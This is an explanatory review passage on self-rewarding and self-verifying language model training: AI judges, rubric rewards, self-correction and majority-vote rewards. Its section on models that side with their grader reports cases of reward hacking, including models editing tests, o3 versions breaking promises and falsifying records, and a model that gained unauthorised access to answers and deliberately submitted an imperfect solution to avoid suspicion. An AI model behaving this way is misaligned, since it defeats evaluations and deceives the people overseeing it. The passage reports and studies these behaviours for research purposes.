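| 1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The agreement figures measure how often the model ranked two responses in the same order as people did.

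Yuan and colleagues report three rounds of training, but the first used only the starting examples, so the model trained on its own ratings just twice. Most of its improvement as a judge came before that. Training on judging examples filtered by human rankings raised its agreement with people by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%. Self-training added another 3 points, even though the later rounds included no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became a better judge because it became better at following instructions in general. But in the last round, the share of its perfect scores that went to the response people ranked highest fell from 44.3% to 43.2%.

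The win rates are harder to interpret because GPT-4 did most of the grading, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. Responses more than doubled in length, so some of the increase in win rates may reflect length rather than quality. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend.

The model improved little at mathematics. On MT-Bench, another test that GPT-4 grades, its score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10. Its accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They expect the gains to level off in realistic settings. They did not study safety or establish whether the loop leads to reward hacking.

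### Teaching the judge to judge

In this loop, judging improves only as a side effect of training on answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds direct training for the judge. The same model writes answers, judges them, and acts as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgements.

For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and judges each of them 11 times. The average scores determine which answers form a pair for DPO, as before. To train the judge, the researchers pick the answer whose scores vary most. The meta-judge compares the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders. A rating formula like those used in chess turns the results into a ranking, and the best and worst judgements form another pair for DPO. This trains the model to produce the kind of judgement that it ranks highly when acting as the meta-judge.

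The researchers also tried to stop answers from growing longer. They used the shortest answer with a score near the top as the preferred one and the longest answer with a score near the bottom as the rejected one. Average length rose only slightly over four rounds, from 1,899 to 2,003 characters.

With judge training, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge accounted for about 4 points of the 16.5-point gain. These win rates are again based on GPT-4's judgments.

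The judge also developed new biases. After one round of training, the meta-judge preferred whichever judgement gave the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0%. As a result, the judge learned to give higher scores. Its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but not for long. Because the meta-judge was the same model in a third role, it gave the loop more feedback but not an independent check.

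For mathematics, judging smaller pieces of work seems to help. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model proposed six versions of each step in a solution and compared them two at a time. The best version became the next step, and the best and worst formed a training pair for DPO. Over three rounds of self-training, a 72-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. With ordinary self-rewarding, it fell from 57.1% to 55.8%.

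These averages exaggerate the contrast, because they weight two competition sets of 30 and 40 problems the same as far larger tests. The whole decline under ordinary self-rewarding amounts to three fewer problems solved on those two sets. A 7-billion-parameter version's results on MATH, a larger benchmark, are better evidence. It gained 3.8 points with judgements of single steps and 1.2 points without them. The judge also depended on other models, since its first training examples came from OpenAI's o1 and from a reward model trained on labelled steps.

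### Rubrics and AI judges in 2025 and 2026

More recently, developers have made the judge's instructions much more specific. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how AI feedback grew from a substitute for human comparisons into a source of rewards for tasks without verifiable answers. Developers usually use a rubric, a list of criteria for a single prompt, like those that Mercor's contractors write. A medical rubric might require the answer to mention a specific drug interaction, whereas a constitution applies the same few principles to every answer.

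*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple formula for turning a rubric into a reward. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all of them. The paper's weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one pitfall criterion, an answer that misses only the important one earns 1.9/2.6, or about 0.73. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

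The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating:

| Basis for the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
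| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A model could therefore write rubrics about as well as people could if it had a good answer to work from, so human expertise was now needed for the reference answer instead of the rubric. But in the paper's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the trained models may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The relative gain was up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that avoids this problem.

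Another team at Scale AI later measured how much a model exploits such a judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on rewards from GPT-4o-mini and checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which GPT-4o-mini had just begun to give the model credit. The share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

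On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, but its mistakes became more common during training. It typically gave full credit to an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, or accepted a point that the answer had only implied. On HealthBench, the model trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

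A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, helped a great deal. The panel rejected between 15% and 28% of the new credit, with no upward trend. Even so, only judges with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Judges without one preferred the original's. The trained model had become more thorough but less accurate, relevant and concise, because most criteria rewarded it for including something. The panel also consists of models, so it is a stronger reference but not ground truth.

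Cost encourages developers to use weaker judges. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which the judge cost about $12 for 50 steps. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the choice of judge affects the trained model even when the rubric stays the same. It proposes using several judges and making their disagreement part of the training signal, which can expose a judge's mistake unless all the judges share it.

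Rubrics can also supplement a reliable check. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, one research team combined verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone. Other researchers use rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning in mathematical solutions that reach the right answer.

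### Models that side with their grader

A model can hack its reward without representing its grader, but a capable model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

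Models from leading laboratories show signs of acting on beliefs about their grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. In another case, Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But written reasoning is an unreliable measure of this behaviour, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

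Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader to see whether their behaviour would change. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences.

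The researchers set two parties against each other because, in early tests with only one, models often inferred that everyone else shared its preference. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please users. The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often they use a given style. If 80% of programs use it when the grader wants it and users do not, and 30% use it when the preferences are reversed, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, which give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. They first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified that party in most cases.

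They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when neither party to the conflict was the grader, which makes it less likely that the later versions had just become more responsive to the documents in general.

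In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who demanded honesty, and the other reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
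|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of these documents. It became mostly honest after learning that the grader valued honesty, but learning that OpenAI's leaders valued honesty made little difference. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify records. Good behaviour in an evaluation may therefore depend on what the model thinks the grader rewards, and it could disappear when the model believes no one is grading.

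Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style choice in short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention any of the tricks these models had learned, so rewarding specific ways of cheating seems to have produced a broader tendency to please the grader.

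The evidence that this tendency grows during ordinary training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not detect. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the promise-breaking rates do not apply to the model OpenAI released.

The grader in the documents was an automated code grader, so the experiment does not directly test how models respond to an AI judge with a constitution or a rubric. But a model trained with such a judge has the same incentive, because it can earn more reward by predicting the judge's verdict whenever that verdict differs from what the developers intended. A better judge would leave fewer such differences to exploit. It would not necessarily stop the model from trying to please its grader, because the model can learn what the new judge prefers.

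## When a model can improve by checking its own answers

Longer answers may explain some of the gains of self-rewarding models. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of checking by measuring how much better a model's answers become, on average, when the model filters them itself, before any further training. If the filtered answers are no better than the rest, filtering has not given the model better answers to learn from.

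### The generation-verification gap

Let f be the model that writes the answers and g the model that checks them. In self-improvement they are the same model. J(f) is the expected quality of f's answers, which for a mathematics problem is simply the probability of a right answer. The checker gives each answer y to a prompt x a score û(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight. Reweighting produces a new distribution of answers, f_w, in which

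f_w(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(û(x, y)).

The simplest choice of w is a filter, which gives a weight of 1 to answers that score above a threshold and 0 to the others. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the verifier accepts 48 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 48/(48 + 16) = 75%, so the gap is 15 points. The gap would be zero if the verifier accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, however strict it was, and negative if it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate.

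A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, even with a perfect checker. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap. For each prompt, they divide the gain by the distance between the model's current quality and the best possible quality, then average the results over prompts. In the example, the model gains 15 of the 40 points available, so the relative gap is 37.5%.

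A model can improve this way only if three conditions hold. Its answers must vary, because filtering identical answers cannot raise their quality. The checking must tend to give better answers more weight. And the retrained model must match the quality of the filtered answers. If retraining loses at most ε of that quality, the new model is better than the old one by at least gap − ε, where the gap is how much better the filtered answers are than the old model's.

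Filtering therefore cannot supply an answer the model never produces. Practice on easier problems might still help a model with harder ones, but Song and colleagues saw no sign of this in their experiments.

### Why repeated filtering stalls

In the example, the filter doubles the odds of a right answer because the verifier accepts right answers twice as often as wrong ones. If those acceptance rates stayed constant and the model matched the accuracy of the filtered answers after each update, its accuracy would rise from 75% to 86% in the second round and 92% in the third.

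The verifier's acceptance rates are unlikely to stay constant, because filtering changes which errors remain. Suppose half of the model's wrong answers contain arithmetic slips, which the verifier always rejects. The other half come from misreading the question, and the verifier accepts these 80% of the time, the same rate as for right answers. Overall it still accepts 40% of wrong answers, so the first round again raises accuracy to 75%. After that, every remaining error is a misreading, and further filtering does not improve accuracy. A verifier with constant rates would produce the same first-round figures but could take the model to 92%.

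Real loops stall about this quickly. Song and colleagues ran one on GSM8K with four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 model. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the larger models stalled about as fast as the smaller ones. Two of the models owed part of their first-round improvement to learning to put the answer in the required format.

The models' answers also became less varied. The researchers measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the model stopped finding some right answers that it had previously found only occasionally. It probably failed to identify these rare answers as right and favoured wrong ones instead. The decline disappeared when the researchers used the correct answers to filter the model's answers. It returned when they used a stronger but imperfect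 checker, a 72-billion-parameter model, to check the answers of a 7-billion-parameter one.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) compares ways of checking a model's solutions over five rounds of training on GSM8K. A model that started at 45.5% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, fell to 41.4% when it trained on its own unchecked solutions. Checking only the final answers raised it to about 47%, where it levelled off. Checking the reasoning as well raised it to 51.2%. However, those checks included a program that tested the arithmetic, so the training did not rely on the model's judgement alone.

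Errors can also become harder to detect as the model improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check GSM8K answers from models of different sizes. Its false positive rate was 12% on answers from the model with half a billion parameters and 55% on answers from the one with 14 billion. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paired different generators and checkers. The gap grew with the checker's capability and shrank with the generator's.

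Rajput and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on corrections of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. This made the model worse, but the verifier did not detect the decline. The error rate it measured in answers delivered to users stayed at about 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, and the exact path could differ in another, but the gap is too large to be sampling error.

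### Which models and tasks have a gap

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. The table gives the GSM8K results for Qwen-1.5 when the model reasoned briefly, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and kept those scoring at least 8.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
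|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 0.95 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.14 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.84 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.69 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.84 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.47 | 15.0% |

The relative gap generally grew with the computing power used in pretraining, while the absolute gap showed no clear trend. Even the largest model gained only about 2.5 points.

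The method of checking mattered a great deal. When models labelled answers "Correct" or "Incorrect" without reasoning first, some medium-sized ones did up to 5.6 points worse than with no filtering. Combining checks often helped. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods each produced gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and requiring an answer to pass all three produced a gap of 3.7 points.

Size alone evidently does not determine whether a model can check its own work. Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, because the smallest ones had no positive gap with nearly every method. The half-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 fits that conclusion, but the Qwen-2 model of the same size had a gap of up to 4.6 points in the same experiments.

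Models often gain little from checking their own answers, even when a task is easy to check in principle. A completed sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, yet most models gained almost nothing from checking their solutions to 4×4 puzzles. A few of the largest models were exceptions. Qwen-2 72B solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but filtering raised its accuracy by 17 points. On trivia questions, no model gained as much as one point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that has not learned a fact has little basis for checking it.

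### Asking a model to revise its answer

A model can also use its judgement to revise one answer instead of filtering many. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this without outside feedback, which they called intrinsic self-correction. Models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then tried again. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one revision and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one revision.

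Some earlier researchers who reported gains had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With the same help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues traced another apparent gain to a poor initial prompt. When they put the full instructions into the first request, the first answers scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

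Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains why accurate models have so much to lose:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate.

A is the initial accuracy, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. A model that starts at 95.5% accuracy and corrects half of its wrong answers still loses accuracy if it changes more than 2.4% of its right answers to wrong ones.

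Zhang tested 29 openly available models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B improved the most on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. Its starting score is suspiciously low, since Song and colleagues measured 49% for the base version of the same model. Some of the answers that revision corrected may therefore have been badly formatted or incomplete rather than badly reasoned.

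Newer models are better at correcting their own answers when those answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be hard to find, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. One revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On the multiple-choice part of a harder reasoning test, Claude Haiku corrected 12.8% of its answers but changed 13.3% from right to wrong.

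The claim that models cannot correct their reasoning is therefore too broad for current models, but revision is still risky when a model has no clear way to test its answer. Stav and colleagues also compared two attempts with one, so their results do not show that revision is the best use of the extra computation. Huang and colleagues had found that a debate between copies of a model reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

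Part of the difficulty may be specific to a model's own mistakes. Tsui (2025) found that a model can correct an error in a user's message yet miss the identical error in its own output. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) recounts that adding the word "Wait" can prompt the correction, and that Tsui attributes the problem to a shortage of corrections in the training examples. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that they accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

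Training can make a model a better checker. A model finds errors more easily when it can compare an attempt with a reference solution. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used this to train a checker that could not see the reference to give the same feedback as a copy of the model that could. On science questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in every earlier attempt, its accuracy was 1.5% without checking, 2.1% with an untrained checker and 21.0% with the trained one. The untrained checker's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated.

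Ground truth entered the process when the checker learned from reference solutions. After this training, the model could apply what it had learned to new problems without reference solutions.

### How close self-training comes to training with answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's own verdicts with ground truth. It uses puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

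The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. The researchers counted a solution as right if enough verdicts were favourable and as wrong if enough were unfavourable, and discarded the rest. They trained the model with DPO to prefer the solutions it had judged right. For comparison, they ran the same training with labels from the answer key. Before training, Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 31.0% on puzzles with two to eight people.

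| Training puzzles | Model's own verdicts | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 2–5 people, mixed | 41.1% | 48.8% |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Using the model's own verdicts produced more than half the gain of using the answer key. Accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people, which were not in the training data, rose from 10.3% to 20.6% with the best schedule. But the self-training figures come from the best of several thresholds for accepting a verdict. After three rounds on the smallest puzzles, accuracy ranged from 40.4% to 44.1% depending on the threshold, and a developer would need some correct answers to choose the best one.

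Gemma 3 12B came much closer. It revised solutions that it had judged wrong, and learned from pairs in which it judged the revision right. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training with the answer key. But the answer-key training did not include revisions, and might have raised accuracy further if it had. The 1-billion-parameter version barely improved under any method that relied on its own verdicts.

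Qi and colleagues found that self-training raised accuracy on a single attempt but left the chance of success within 32 attempts largely unchanged. The model mostly became more reliable at puzzles it could already sometimes solve. It gained much less when it trained on open-ended mathematics and science problems. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on problems involving tables. The researchers suspect that the model could not reliably tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones, though the change in training problems may also have contributed.

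### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models can recognise many facts they cannot recall, although Song and colleagues' trivia test had seemed to show no such gap. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to judge statements about a fact before they could answer a direct question about it. After further training on unrelated facts, their recall collapsed while their recognition declined more slowly.

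The same difference appears in much larger models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise the accuracy of those that remain to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.06), or about 87%.

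That calculation is probably far too optimistic. Davidson and colleagues supplied the scores that GPT 5.4 judged, but a model improving itself has to produce the candidates. It may never produce the right one, and it is likely to find its own wrong answers plausible. This would explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap even though models recognise facts better than they recall them. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether repeated sampling and filtering would work.

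When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one too. A model that checks its own training data could therefore approve outdated information that it would no longer write.

### Building harder answers from easier ones

All these methods work poorly on problems the model almost never solves, because there are few right answers to select. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model solve the parts of a problem separately. A fixed rule or the model combines the partial answers, and the model is then trained to produce the combined answer directly. It can then answer the parts of still harder problems.

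For example, a model that can add short numbers can add 1133 and 2244 by working out that 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, then joining the results to get 3377. In this way, a small model that started with numbers of up to 7 digits learned to add numbers of up to 23 digits. Training it on its direct answers to the longer sums brought little or no improvement.

A combined answer can be wrong because the model makes a mistake on a part or because the rule for joining the parts fails. If ε is the probability of at least one mistake on the parts, and ξ is the probability that the rule gives a wrong result even when every part is right, the error rate of the combined answers is at most ε + ξ. With five parts, a 2% error rate on each and a rule that never fails, at most 10% of the combined answers are wrong. They are then better training data than the model's direct answers if more than 10% of the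 direct answers are wrong.

Accuracy on the parts matters because mistakes accumulate. In a task of finding routes through connected rooms, a model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

If the rule for combining answers is faulty, the result can be wrong even when every part is right. Joining the sums of separate blocks of digits fails when a digit has to carry from one block to the next. Without a filter, the addition model improved at first and then got worse. When Shin and colleagues removed the examples with such carries, the model kept improving and even learned to carry between blocks in new sums, probably because it had seen carries within blocks.

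Filtering can also leave gaps in the training data. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The researchers joined two shorter strings to make each long one and took the longer of their two longest runs as the answer, so no training answer was longer than the longest run in either part. The model did well on most strings but almost always failed when a run crossed the join and was three symbols longer than any run in either part.

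The method also worked on more practical tasks. Qwen3.5-2B learned to write sequences of text-processing commands from examples it had made by joining correct single commands. After three rounds, it was right on 88% of sequences of two to six commands when it had practised combining all of those commands, and on 46% when it knew the commands individually but had not practised combining any of them. On multi-step questions, the first combined answers were correct 45% of the time for a 2-billion-parameter model and 65% for a 9-billion-parameter one, and the smaller model improved less.

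People still supply important information in these experiments by deciding how to divide each problem and often how to combine the parts. That may take much less work than labelling every answer, but it requires a problem with a known structure. Shin and colleagues leave open how a model could discover and test such a structure itself.

Imperfect combined answers can also prepare a model for training with a reliable check. In one experiment, a model had to apply five operations in a row to a piece of text, and a program rewarded only correct results. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never produced a correct result, so it had no reward to learn from. After brief training on its own combined answers, only 77% of which were correct, it solved some of the problems and improved steadily from there. The program's rewards could then correct mistakes the model had learned from those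 answers.

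## Training on a model's own majority vote or confidence

When neither an answer key nor a program can check the result, researchers have tried using a model's own majority vote or confidence as the reward. The majority vote is useful because a model's most common answer over many attempts is right more often than a single attempt. Rewarding confidence relies on the assumption that a model is usually more certain when it is right. Both rewards raise accuracy at first, sometimes almost as much as an answer key does. But in long training runs on many problems, accuracy has often collapsed while the reward kept rising.

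### Rewards without an answer key

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a test without showing them the answers. The model writes N answers to question x, and the reward for answer yᵢ is

r(x, yᵢ) = 1 if ans(yᵢ) = arg maxₐ Σⱼ 1[ans(yⱼ) = a], and 0 otherwise.

Here ans(y) is the final result in answer y, and the sum counts how many of the N answers give the result a. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it gives the most common result, even if that result has far less than half of the votes. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them, comparing answers within a group as in the training of DeepSeek-R1.

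Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama 3.1 8B started at a similar level on MATH-500, 48.6%, but reached only 63.7%. Some of the difference may be specific to Qwen models, which benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness, as Wilson, Huang and Huang point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

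Confidence rewards do not need a vote. One version averages the log-probability that the model assigned to each token of its own answer:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where |y| is the number of tokens. An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, and one whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, whether or not either is right.

*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches by training three models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. Its confidence reward was higher when the model concentrated its probability on a few possible next tokens. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

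| Model | Before training | Confidence | Majority vote | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.3% | 29.2% | 27.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0% | 44.0% | 46.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9% | 47.1% | 50.2% | 53.5% |

Training on majority-vote answers achieved 82% of the gain from training on the answer key for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 62% for the larger one, but only 12% for Llama.

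### Models that also write the problems

*R-Zero* (2025) also needs no existing set of problems. Two copies of a model, the Challenger and the Solver, take turns training. The Challenger writes problems, and its reward is highest when about half of the Solver's attempts agree on an answer, with a penalty for repetitive problems. The Solver then trains on these problems, using its own majority answers as labels. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks with this method.

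The Challenger's reward favours problems on which the vote is close, where the majority answer is more likely to be wrong. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) found a similar decline in a system of this kind, from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth, judged against human-verified answers. The model's average score in mathematics peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh.

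Harder problems do not fully explain the decline. On the same fifth-round problems, a model trained with a memory of its earlier weaknesses produced correct labels 72% of the time. *Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids the difficulty by having one model write and solve coding tasks, which a computer can check by running the code.

### What the reward teaches

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards "sharpen" a model, which means that they make its existing preferences stronger. Their main theorem concerns majority voting on a single problem. Let p be the probability that the model gives its majority answer, and let β be the weight of a penalty for drifting from the current model. If training continued until it had fully optimised the current reward, the new probability would be

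p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 50% rises to 73% after one step, 88% after two, and 95% after three. A real training step produces only part of each increase.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every step makes it more likely. It concludes that this answer's probability p approaches 1, so the model ends up always giving the answer it initially preferred. (The proof needs a slightly stronger assumption, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1. Otherwise p could keep rising but level off below 1.) *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion.

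He and colleagues checked this by training a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 attempts per step. On each problem, the most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the votes. The same answer stayed in the lead throughout and had more than 98% after 50 steps. The researchers also sketch a similar argument for most confidence rewards.

Sharpening can raise average accuracy while making some problems impossible for the model. Suppose two types of problem are equally common. On the first type, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the second, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 45%. Full sharpening raises accuracy on the first type to 100% and lowers it on the second to 0%, so overall accuracy rises to 50%, while the average reward rises from 0.55 to 1. Training with an answer key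 could instead have reinforced the 30% of attempts at the second type that were right. If the second type made up 60% of the problems, full sharpening would lower overall accuracy from 42% to 40%.

In both cases, the final accuracy equals the share of problems on which the initial majority was right. The theorem therefore cannot explain a model that does better than its initial majority, or one that loses problems on which the majority was right. Both happen in practice. He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 68.1% after training, while a vote among 1,024 answers from the original model was right only 50.8% of the time. (They describe the test as AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches the one that Zuo and colleagues give for AMC, an easier competition.)

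### The rise and fall of accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Training on the majority vote at first matched or slightly beat training with the answer key. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell. The researchers tried five rewards and many training settings, and nearly all runs eventually got worse. Their most stable settings delayed the collapse until about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the problems.

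The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favoured very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Averaging confidence over the tokens led to repetitive text, because a model can predict a repeated phrase confidently. Performance under majority voting declined more gradually, but it can end just as badly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives the example of a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way on science questions for 846 steps. The model answered 0 to both a question about dissolving sugar and one about a turning wheel. Its reasoning contained the right result each time, but all its attempts ended with 0, so they agreed with one another and earned the full reward.

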